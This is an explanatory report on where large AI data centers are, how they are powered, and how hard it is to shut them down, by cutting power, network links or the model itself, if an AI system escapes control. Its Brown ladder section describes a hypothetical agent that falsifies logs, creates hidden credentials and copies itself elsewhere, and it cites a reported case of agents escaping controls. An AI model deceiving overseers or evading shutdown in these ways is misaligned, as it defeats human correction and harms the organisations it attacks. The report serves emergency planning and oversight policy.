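# Where AI data centers are built and powered, and whether they can be shut down in an emergency

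## What does it mean to shut down an AI data center?

An AI data center is a building, or a cluster of buildings, full of specialised computers that train and run AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large data centers through satellite images and permits, counts neighbouring buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometres apart. The computers need a lot of electricity, so people who worry about a dangerous AI system often propose cutting its power. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, September 2026) reported that a bipartisan "AI Kill Switch Act" was before the US Congress and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested mandatory kill switches. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) objected that nobody has made clear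 who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off, or when using it would be justified. What it would shut off depends partly on electrical equipment.

### From the power line to the chip

Electricity reaches a large site over high-voltage transmission lines, which a utility owns and a regional grid operator supervises. One campus can need its own lines and its own substation, the fenced yard where transformers lower the voltage. According to *MegaWatt Mayhem*, a 2025 Idaho National Laboratory study by Enriquez-Contreras, Alam and colleagues, utilities once planned this way only for major power plants. Many data center companies also ask for two feeds from separate substations because they aim for 99.999% availability, or less than 5.3 minutes of downtime a year.

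*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers, describes how the incoming power reaches the servers. A transformer steps the supply down to between 11,000 and 15,000 volts, and a network at that voltage carries it through the building. Switchgear (cabinets of heavy switches and circuit breakers) connects or isolates parts of this network. Backup generators, usually diesel engines, also feed into the network. Another transformer lowers the voltage to about 400 volts for the server racks. Most data centers also have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that carries the load for seconds to minutes until the generators take over. A site that only trains AI models can do without a UPS if its software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the work so far from which the job can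 resume.

If the grid voltage leaves the range that the computers tolerate, a site with backup equipment switches to batteries and then to generators. It responds the same way whether the utility disconnected it deliberately or a storm brought down a line. The designers spent a lot of money to keep the chips running through such an outage.

The chips sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's standard rack for AI work holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation, and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack. All of that power becomes heat. A liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to a water loop. Large chillers or cooling towers outside then release it into the air.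 Based on Epoch AI's overhead figures, the GPUs take about 41% of a site's power at peak and the rest of the computing equipment about 30%. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses account for the rest.

Very fast connections inside the site let tens of thousands of chips work on one job. Fibre-optic lines connect the site to the internet, usually through several private carriers. Cutting these outside lines would be enough in some emergencies, because the AI system could no longer answer users or act on other people's machines, although the chips would keep computing.

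### One site in numbers

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how large an AI data center can be. Crusoe (2025), the company that designed and built it, announced eight buildings with a total power capacity of 1,200 megawatts and up to 50,000 Nvidia GB200-generation chips in each, or up to 400,000 in total. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two buildings began operating around 1 November 2026. The computing equipment alone now has a capacity of 824 megawatts and can do the work of about 1.02 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit for comparing computing power.

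The average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Energy use in homes*. That averages 1.2 kilowatts, so the campus at full capacity uses as much power as a million households. Data centers typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity, so on an ordinary day the Abilene campus would be closer to 600,000 to 800,000 households.

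No single company controls the whole campus. Lancium, an energy company, handles the land and the grid connection. Crusoe builds and operates the site, according to AIM Research's *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout*. Oracle owns the chips, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that Oracle was in charge of operating the supercomputer, Data Center Dynamics reported. OpenAI uses the supercomputer. In principle, OpenAI can stop its own software, Oracle can switch off the servers, and Crusoe can cut power to the buildings at the breakers. The utility can disconnect the campus from the grid, but the campus would still have its on-site gas turbines, which supply it alongside the grid.

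A hyperscale data center, the very large type that cloud companies use, typically serves one customer. In a colocation data center, many customers rent space for their machines, and cutting power to the building shuts them all down.

### Stopping a site and stopping a system

Companies use these chips for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well on vast amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or to operate an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* estimates that a recent training run of a leading model took about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and that a single chatbot response takes about 10<sup>14</sup>. By those figures, one training run takes as much computing as about a trillion responses.

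Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and copying the file leaves the original unchanged.

"Shutting down" has two meanings that should be kept separate. A site shutdown stops all AI chips at one location from computing until someone authorised restarts them. A system shutdown stops every running copy of a given AI system, wherever it runs. A site shutdown halts a training run that sits entirely at that site. It may not stop a finished model in commercial use, because copies may be running in many places and the weights may be stored in even more.

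*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, points out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more places could host a dangerous system than could have built one. It adds that those places tend to be smaller and harder to spot. Public data on smaller sites is also limited. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that its database misses many data centers below 100 megawatts, and that even at a well-documented site the identity of the user is often secret. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and that doing the same globally is "an almost impossible thing to do". He also thought that local measures could be enough for the incidents so far.

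### Three occasions for stopping

Governments or companies might agree in advance to pause AI computing if models reach a level of ability that the parties consider too dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists what such a halt would need, including thresholds of capability and computing power that trigger a response, criteria for which data centers to monitor, and controls at the sites. Because operators would have notice, they could finish jobs, save checkpoints and power down in order, and a delay of some days would probably matter little. The main difficulty is proving to everyone else that the chips are off and will stay off.

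Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks, and the system does what its user asks. The provider can close the person's account, and if it hesitates, a court can order it to act because the company is known. It would make no sense to shut down a campus as large as the one in Abilene to stop one customer.

Loss of control occurs when human oversight fails to constrain an AI system acting on its own. Colgan and colleagues use RAND's definition and distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary breakdowns, which both have an owner whom the authorities can order to act. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) described at least a small example, in which AI agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI afterwards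 overhauled its response system and said it wanted "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Loss of control is also the only one of these occasions on which the system may work against the people trying to stop it.

### The Brown ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to loss of control in six escalating steps. Cutting grid power comes last because they consider it the least precise and most costly.

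| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer; deployer (the firm running the system) | The system conceals what it is doing, or no human is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
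| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges where networks meet, colocation operator | There are many private parties to reach and one missed path is a problem; the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

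They illustrate the ladder with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data center. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts to extract payments. Step 1 turns up nothing because the agent feeds the firm false logs. Step 2 fails because the agent has created credentials for itself and no full list of them exists. Step 3 fails because the developer licensed the model out and has no operational control over the adapted version or its hardware. After all three steps, the agent is still running, but the building it runs in is known.

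The developer or deployer might fail to act because it is unwilling, it has lost the technical means, its own tools are compromised, or people cannot agree in time that control has been lost. Colgan and colleagues argue that these failures could happen together without extraordinary bad luck, because a capable system could cause them by deceiving or coercing the people in charge or by falsifying what they see. That argument is reasonable for a very capable system, but with weaker ones the likelier problem may be unwillingness, which doesn't depend on the system deceiving anyone. Vermeer told Hall that a shutdown would lose a company money and weaken its competitive position, so a firm might not use even a simple switch.

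The steps differ in what they stop. Only step 3 targets the system itself. Steps 2 and 5 isolate it but leave the chips running. Steps 4 and 6 both aim to shut down the site, but step 4 is stronger because the operator can switch off the generators and batteries as well as the grid supply, while the utility controls only its own line. Later steps are therefore more disruptive but not necessarily more reliable. Colgan and colleagues themselves call grid disconnection a weak backstop at best, and they doubt that US authorities could lawfully order it fast enough. They add that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

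### CSET's levels of intervention

*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, published in November 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies shutdown actions differently. It groups them by the layers of technology that an AI system needs, from chips and buildings through networks to software. Each layer has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with the technical ability to carry out a shutdown, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Within each layer, the actions range from narrow to broad. On the network, an intervention owner can block one internet address or break the connections between many. In the physical infrastructure, an intervention owner can disconnect a single chip or a whole data center.

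The Brown ladder has a single scale of escalation, while CSET has two independent scales for which layer to act on and how much else the action disrupts. In the invented hacking case, the colocation operator could in principle cut power to the racks that the firm rents without affecting the other tenants. The ladder does not show this option because it has only one step for "the facility".

A precise shutdown depends on information. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that anyone issuing an order should know where the incident originates, what least disruptive action would halt it, who is responsible for that action and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. When someone misuses a commercial service, the provider can often answer these questions from its own records. An agent that falsifies logs can obscure where the incident originates, and officials who cannot tell which racks matter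 will have to choose between switching off too much and switching off too little. Feldgoise and colleagues accept that an escaped agent may call for broader and more disruptive measures.

### Four properties of a shutdown

Four properties determine how useful a shutdown method is at any layer. The first is speed, the time from the order until the last chip stops. This excludes the time people need to notice a problem and agree on it, which can be much longer, as the several weeks in the hacking case suggest. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cautions that if an AI system's abilities grew very abruptly, quicker shutdown mechanisms for servers or data centers might be only "a minor palliative".

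A site is completely shut down when none of its chips are still computing, even on power from batteries, generators or a gas turbine. Shutting down an AI system completely means that no copy of it is running anywhere.

Reversibility means how easily authorised people can restart everything and how much they lose in the meantime. A training site with recent checkpoints loses little. Some alarms will be false, and an official who can undo a mistake easily and with little loss will be readier to act on incomplete evidence. The shutdown still has to hold against anyone else who tries to reverse it, including the AI system.

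Harm to others includes harm to anyone who depends on the same equipment but has no part in the emergency, including other tenants in the building, a hospital or bank whose software runs there, and nearby grid customers. Even an abrupt drop in demand can hurt them. Meier and colleagues warn that when several large loads disconnect at once, the resulting frequency and voltage problems could cause cascading outages. An operator with an hour to act can warn the grid control room and then shut down a gigawatt campus in stages, but one with only a minute might have to open the main breakers despite the risk to others.

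## Where is the largest AI compute, and what decides where it goes?

Epoch AI's database is the most detailed public record of large AI data centers. In early December 2026 it covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the capacity of the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, almost double New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI counts 15 of these sites in Texas, 7 each in Ohio and Virginia, and 4 each in Nebraska and Iowa. The five sites with the most power also have the most computing capacity, though in a slightly different order.

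| Site | Place | Chip owner | Users | IT power (megawatts) | Capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
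| Fairwater Atlanta | Near Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and Cursor makes an AI programming tool. The table's information on users comes from data that Epoch AI published in June 2026. Anthropic was then using six operating sites, whose chips belonged to three companies.

The ranking of the largest AI data centers changes so quickly that an emergency planner's list of priority sites would be out of date within months. New Carlisle still had the most power capacity in early November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, and Colossus 2 has gained 300 megawatts since then.

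Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months. That estimate uses only ten observations, several from the same sites, and when Epoch AI varied the data to reflect uncertainty, estimated growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. The record for power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more work per watt, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The largest campus it tracks for the following year, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,260 megawatts.

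### From satellite image to chip count

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. It finds some by accident, as when its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft buildings in Ohio while looking for part of Prometheus. They distinguish AI data centers from warehouses on satellite images by looking for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and a substation. The cooling is the hardest to hide because, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), billions of dollars' worth of equipment would overheat without it.

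Epoch AI also estimates a data center's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the site converts to almost exactly the same capacity. Some of the heat comes from power supplies and lighting, so Epoch AI divides the cooling capacity by an overhead factor to get the power of the IT equipment. It then multiplies that by 1.2 for the big cloud companies, or 1.4 for other firms, to get the peak power of the whole facility.

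If the owner has not disclosed its chips, the researchers infer the type from what the company was buying shortly before the site opened. They then estimate the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment. This total is about 1.74 times the chip's own draw, so a site with 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 57,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each.

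Local permits help check these estimates. A data center in the United States normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists their number and size. But plans change, and some local governments do not publish the documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on permits and company statements. It recommends satellite images as an independent check that could also support future AI agreements.

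Some satellite images show whether a site is running. Moving fans leave coloured smears, and working cooling towers can give off visible vapour. Snow in the fan openings of some chillers at Alibaba's Zhangbei data center in China suggested that those chillers were off, according to notes in a copy of Epoch AI's data that Globaia (2026) published. Inspectors could use the same signs to check whether a site had stopped. But an image captures only one moment, and chillers can be idle while the chips keep working.

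Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An early estimate for the Fairwater site in Wisconsin was much further off, at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts, because the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Chip estimates can shift even more. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Zhangbei had the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s in January 2026. By September, the estimate for the same date in Globaia's copy of the data was about 32,000, based on the assumption that the site holds Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. An authority can therefore be fairly confident that a large site exists, and know roughly how much power it uses, but still be quite wrong about its computing capacity.

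### What the database misses

Epoch AI compared its totals with worldwide chip sales and estimates that its data covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. In November 2025, its data covered about 15%, across 13 American sites.

The database leaves out many smaller sites and most data centers that opened before 2024. Buildings without obvious cooling equipment are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips with no visible fans outside. Shared buildings are harder still. SpaceXAI runs about 12,400 chips in part of a multi-tenant building in Atlanta, where the cooling also serves the other tenants and so can't be used to estimate SpaceXAI's share. The chip count came from documents the company submitted to a local development authority. The cluster uses about 17 megawatts, little more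 than 1% of the power of Colossus 2.

Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data center, whether or not a network connects them, so one entry on its list may be several buildings that someone would have to switch off separately.

### The United States, China and the Gulf

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so is spread across all other countries, including the Gulf states. These shares come largely from customs records.

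China's share is especially uncertain. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by then. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Nobody outside the smuggling trade knows which buildings those chips went to. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries in an Epoch AI dataset as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce.

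Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the better documented sites. Three buildings there have started operating since June 2025, the latest in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, and will reach 141,000 in early 2028. In a November 2026 report, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI's Ben Cottier put the site's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2 has grown since, and the figure is now about 5.5%.

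The chips at Horinger, Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, are also less efficient than the newest American ones. By Epoch AI's estimates, Abilene gets about 2.6 times as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger. A Chinese site using Horinger's chips would need more than 2,000 megawatts of IT power to match Abilene. A site that large, with the cooling equipment it would need, would be very hard to hide from satellites.

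Most of the Gulf's capacity is still only planned. According to Epoch AI, the Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt of a campus in Abu Dhabi that may eventually reach five gigawatts. OpenAI is due to use it. In June, Epoch AI projected that the campus would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents by December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028, more than any site operating today. The war with Iran could delay the project, and Iran's military has publicly threatened the campus.

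### Why companies build where they do

Companies mostly build AI data centers where they can get power soon. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, modelled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. In the United States, opening a year late would cost the owner $543 million over the life of the site. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks would cost $338 million. A hot climate, which makes cooling less efficient, would cost only $60 million more than a cool one such as Finland's.

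Delay is expensive because a site of this size can bring in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80% of the initial cost, and their price is similar everywhere, so cheap land or labour makes little difference. One Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that power is currently the overriding factor.

An AI data center takes an estimated 22 months from project approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (before any delay from the war), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The American figure assumes a favourable place such as Texas. Grid connections cause much of the delay, and in North America the wait for a large transformer now averages more than two years. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site.

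These calculations all depend on contestable assumptions about revenue, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge. If AI computing became less profitable, the price of power would matter more. Still, what companies are doing fits the conclusion that delay matters most. OpenAI had the first phase of Abilene running in 13 months, while the American firm Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to operating a smaller data center there.

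Land, fibre and local consent are more like entry requirements. A gigawatt campus needs a lot of open ground (the one in Abu Dhabi will span ten square miles) and high-capacity fibre lines. Many of the new American sites are in the Midwest and South, near major power infrastructure and fibre networks. Local opposition and slow permits can rule a site out, or delay a project so much that the developer goes elsewhere.

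In this calculation, a company gains nothing by choosing a site that is easy to shut down. A shutdown requirement that delayed the opening by three months would cost the owner of the imaginary data center $178 million, so developers would have a strong reason to resist it or build in another state. But a requirement they knew about before they started designing might cause no delay.

### Dense clusters and remote campuses

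Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, has the world's densest concentration of data centers. They first clustered around an early meeting point of internet networks, and cloud companies kept building there because they were willing to pay for fast connections to one another and to millions of users. But none of the five largest AI sites is in Virginia. STACK Infrastructure's NVA02, one of the sites Epoch AI tracks in the region, had about 61,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026. Epoch's database did not include the chips' owner or user.

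An official trying to stop AI computing in such a cluster would have to deal with many operators whose buildings stand close together and may share grid equipment with businesses unrelated to AI. The official might not know which buildings to include. A campus like Abilene is simpler because it has its own substation and the companies involved are publicly known. A single order there would also stop far more chips.

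Some large AI data centers are in or near cities, such as Colossus 2 in Memphis and Prometheus in a suburb of Columbus. A site's distance from homes mainly affects who would suffer from a shutdown. The number of parties an authority must reach depends more on whether one company controls the whole site.

Training is best suited to giant campuses because it needs huge numbers of closely connected chips. The campuses can be far from any city, since no user is waiting for an answer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues already consider 100 megawatts too small for training the most advanced models. Inference can run on sites of almost any size, including CoreWeave's 28-megawatt building in Dalton, Georgia, and its 42-megawatt one in southern Norway. Large campuses also run inference. Companies have shown that they can spread a training run over several campuses, but so far only for models less advanced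 than the leading ones. Epoch AI does not record which jobs run where, so nobody can use its data to count the sites that serve a particular model.

### How many sites hold half of the compute?

The site-by-site data that Epoch AI published in June 2026 allows a count. Taking each site's latest estimate up to 11 June and leaving out projections, 39 operating sites had a total of about 7.7 million H100-equivalents, so half is 3.85 million. The seven largest were:

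- Prometheus, 760,000
- New Carlisle, 690,000
- Colossus 2, 560,000
- Abilene, 510,000
- Fairwater Wisconsin, 450,000
- Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000
- Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, 310,000

Together they had 3.65 million. Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site in Memphis, had another 280,000. These eight sites held 3.93 million, half of the tracked compute. All eight were in the United States, and their chips belonged to six companies.

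It now takes more sites to reach half of the tracked IT power, partly because Epoch AI has added many smaller ones. In December the five largest sites had 28% of that power. None of the other 94 has more than 636 megawatts, so reaching half would take at least six of them, or eleven sites in all. On Epoch AI's central estimate, the database covers less than half of the world's AI compute, so those eleven sites would have only about 23% of it, and shutting down all 99 tracked sites would leave more than half of it running.

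Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An order to their five American head offices could in principle reach more chips than visits to every site in the database, including chips in buildings that satellite analysts have not found. It would miss SpaceXAI, which owns the largest site, and nearly all the AI chips in China. The owner of the chips also does not always run the building.

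How much the missing sites matter depends on the emergency. Governments might be able to halt the training of the most advanced models by shutting down a few dozen large, visible campuses, at least while companies keep each training run at one site. But a finished model that had escaped its developer's control could run at any of the sites missing from the database.

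## What happens when a data center's grid power is cut?

At most data centers, the computers keep running. Batteries take over within milliseconds, diesel generators start within seconds, and the fuel on site can last for days. Some new AI training sites have far less backup, so a power cut could stop their chips almost immediately.

### From milliseconds to days

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, described the usual types of uninterruptible power supply (UPS) in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). In a centralised design, each UPS supplies 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment from a large battery bank. In a decentralised design, units of 3 to 4 kilowatts sit in the racks. Some sites instead use a rotary UPS, in which a constantly spinning flywheel drives a generator when the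 grid fails, until a diesel engine takes over.

After a brief disturbance, the grid voltage usually recovers within milliseconds and a battery UPS switches the load straight back to the grid. If the utility has disconnected the line for good, the batteries keep discharging and the backup generators start. A diesel generator often needs about ten seconds to reach full speed and take on the load.

Large sites usually have hundreds of generators of 2 to 4 megawatts each, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. One Amazon data center in Manassas, Virginia, has 93, with a total capacity of about 230 megawatts. By the end of 2025, Virginia had permitted more than 10,500 generators at data centers. Together they could produce 27 gigawatts, more than the record demand of 25.2 gigawatts in the zone of Dominion Energy, the state's main utility. Fuel stored on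 site can last up to 96 hours.

A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a litre of fuel. A data center drawing 100 megawatts uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours in 24 hours, so its generators would burn about 600,000 litres a day. Four days' supply would be 2.4 million litres. A large road tanker carries roughly 35,000 litres, so the site would need about 17 deliveries a day once that supply ran out. A campus drawing 1,000 megawatts would need about 170 a day.

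In principle, an authority could disconnect a site from the grid, forbid fuel deliveries and wait for its fuel to run out. But four days is far too long in most emergencies, and a site running below full power could last longer.

Air pollution rules also limit generator use. Under the US Clean Air Act, a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces much stricter permitting, and Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could emit that much in a few hours. The rules discourage routine use but don't physically prevent a site from running its generators, and the government may order sites to run on backup during a power shortage.

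### AI sites with less backup

Microsoft built its Fairwater site near Atlanta, one of the five largest AI data centers by power, without on-site generation or a UPS for the GPUs. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the local grid is reliable enough that the GPUs need neither. The company was aiming for 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, and wanted to save money and open sooner. The site has some energy storage, which Microsoft says is for smoothing out fluctuations in demand. Microsoft's description covers only the GPUs, so the network equipment and data storage may still have backup.

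Meta has made a similar compromise by housing some of its servers in metal-framed tents, each with about 30 megawatts of server capacity and a single power supply. In *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025), Meta's engineers accept that these buildings will have more downtime than the company's ordinary ones. A few months earlier, an accident outside one data center had forced Meta to switch it off. Meta's ordinary buildings, by contrast, had kept all their servers on through two serious substation failures, one of which took three months to repair.

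Training can tolerate such interruptions better than most business computing can. Uptime Institute's *Resiliency considerations with DLC* (2023) says that technical computing, including neural network training, often runs in batches, so an interruption does not directly affect revenue. That argument is weaker for a campus that also serves paying users.

Other AI sites have plenty of backup power. The plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, included 238 diesel emergency generators. An emergency planner would therefore need to know what equipment each site has. At a site like Fairwater Atlanta, cutting the grid connection would probably stop the GPUs at once and erase any work since the last checkpoint. But the GPUs could restart as soon as the power returned, so the authorities would have to keep the site disconnected.

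### Switching off the chips directly

Many data centers have an emergency power-off control that covers a single computer room. It disconnects the computers from every supply, including the UPS, and usually stops the room's ventilation too. Its main purpose is to protect firefighters from live equipment.

Not every data center has an emergency power-off button. The US National Electrical Code requires one only in computer rooms whose builders want to use the code's more flexible wiring rules, and some operators avoid them because people have pressed them by accident. A campus with several buildings might have many separate controls. An emergency power-off also gives the software no time to save a checkpoint. If the operator has more time, it can save the work, shut down the servers through their management software and then open the breakers that supply the racks.

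Chips also stop when they lose their cooling. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* warns that a high-power chip can reach its temperature limit and be forced to shut down less than a second after the coolant stops circulating. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) also puts the time to reach a critical temperature in seconds. Both companies sell data center equipment and so have a reason to stress the danger, but their estimates are plausible for a rack that produces more than 100 kilowatts of heat. If the pumps keep working and only the chillers outside fail, the chips should run longer because the water in the cooling loop has to warm up first.

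If the cooling pumps have no backup power, a grid failure could stop liquid-cooled chips even while the chips' UPS is working. Vertiv claims that most liquid cooling systems have no dedicated backup supply, but these systems may share the servers' UPS.

Cooling failures have shut down servers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In May 2026, overheating at a data center in Northern Virginia led to a loss of power, according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*, and some services still had problems the next morning. According to CyberMaterial's *AWS EC2 outage in US-EAST-1*, AWS had extra cooling running by 10:11 p.m. Pacific time on the first evening, but it restored the server racks only gradually.

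In an earlier failure in Tokyo, a bug disabled AWS's cooling control system. The cooling should then have switched to maximum, but in one data center it shut down instead. The Stack's *AWS outage halts Coinbase trades* reports that an emergency mode for removing hot air also failed, and servers powered off once the temperature passed a set limit. Engineers had to check the equipment by hand.

Overheating would be a bad way to shut down a site on purpose. Vertiv cautions that memory, power regulators and storage may lack the thermal protection that the chips have, so heat could damage them and make the shutdown harder to reverse. An operator should turn off the computers first and leave the cooling running until the equipment has cooled.

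### The Virginia events of 2024 and 2026

Large groups of data centers in Northern Virginia suddenly disconnected from the grid in July 2024, February 2025 and July 2026. The February 2025 event involved about 1,500 megawatts. NERC investigated the July 2024 event. Dominion and PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., have published preliminary findings on the July 2026 event.

| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
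|---|---|---|
| Cause | Failed lightning arrestor on a 230,000-volt line | Loose conductor on a 230,000-volt line |
| Load that left the grid | About 1,500 megawatts | About 3,800 megawatts |
| Sites | About 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations | No count from PJM or Dominion; sites were in two clusters, in Loudoun and Prince William counties |
| Highest frequency (normally 60 hertz) | 60.047 hertz | 60.092 hertz |
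| Effect on voltage | Rose to 7% above its nominal level | Rose enough to make more data centers disconnect |
| Return to the grid | Hours later for most of the load | Within 30 minutes |

In 2024, automatic equipment kept switching a damaged power line back on in case the fault had cleared. This is normal practice, but the fault was permanent, so the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second, until protective equipment disconnected the line.

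At many of the data centers, a control system counts such dips. If it counts three within a minute, it typically switches the site to backup power, and the site stays there until someone reconnects it manually. Sites with a rotary UPS also tend to stay off the grid until staff switch them back. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid then. The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of these customers. The data centers' owners told NERC that their sites had moved to backup power in response to the disturbance.

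*Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) put the individual losses at 2 to 85 megawatts. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* counted 60 data centers and warned that blackouts could have occurred across the state if PJM and Dominion had not quickly reduced generation. NERC, however, found that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level, and frequency returned to normal in about four minutes, but operators had to disconnect capacitor banks, which raise voltage, to bring the voltage back down to its usual range.

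The 2026 event was the largest of its kind that PJM has experienced, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). At 7:56 a.m., a conductor slipped out of the metal sleeve that held it. Dominion suspects the sleeve had overheated because of badly tightened bolts. Automatic equipment again tried to restore the line, and 24 seconds after the first fault, data centers with a load of 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power.

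When so much demand disappears, less power flows through the lines and the voltage rises. About a minute later, the high voltage caused data centers using another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. These preliminary figures add up to somewhat more than PJM's total of about 3,800 megawatts. Experts told Reuters reporter McLaughlin that people from Washington to Chicago could have noticed the disturbance.

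PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 allowed by NERC's standard. Extra capacitor banks disconnected automatically, and operators took further steps to lower the voltage. Dominion's protective equipment had worked as designed and cleared each fault within a twentieth of a second. PJM reported that Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, argued that the data centers were too sensitive and were "disconnecting too early".

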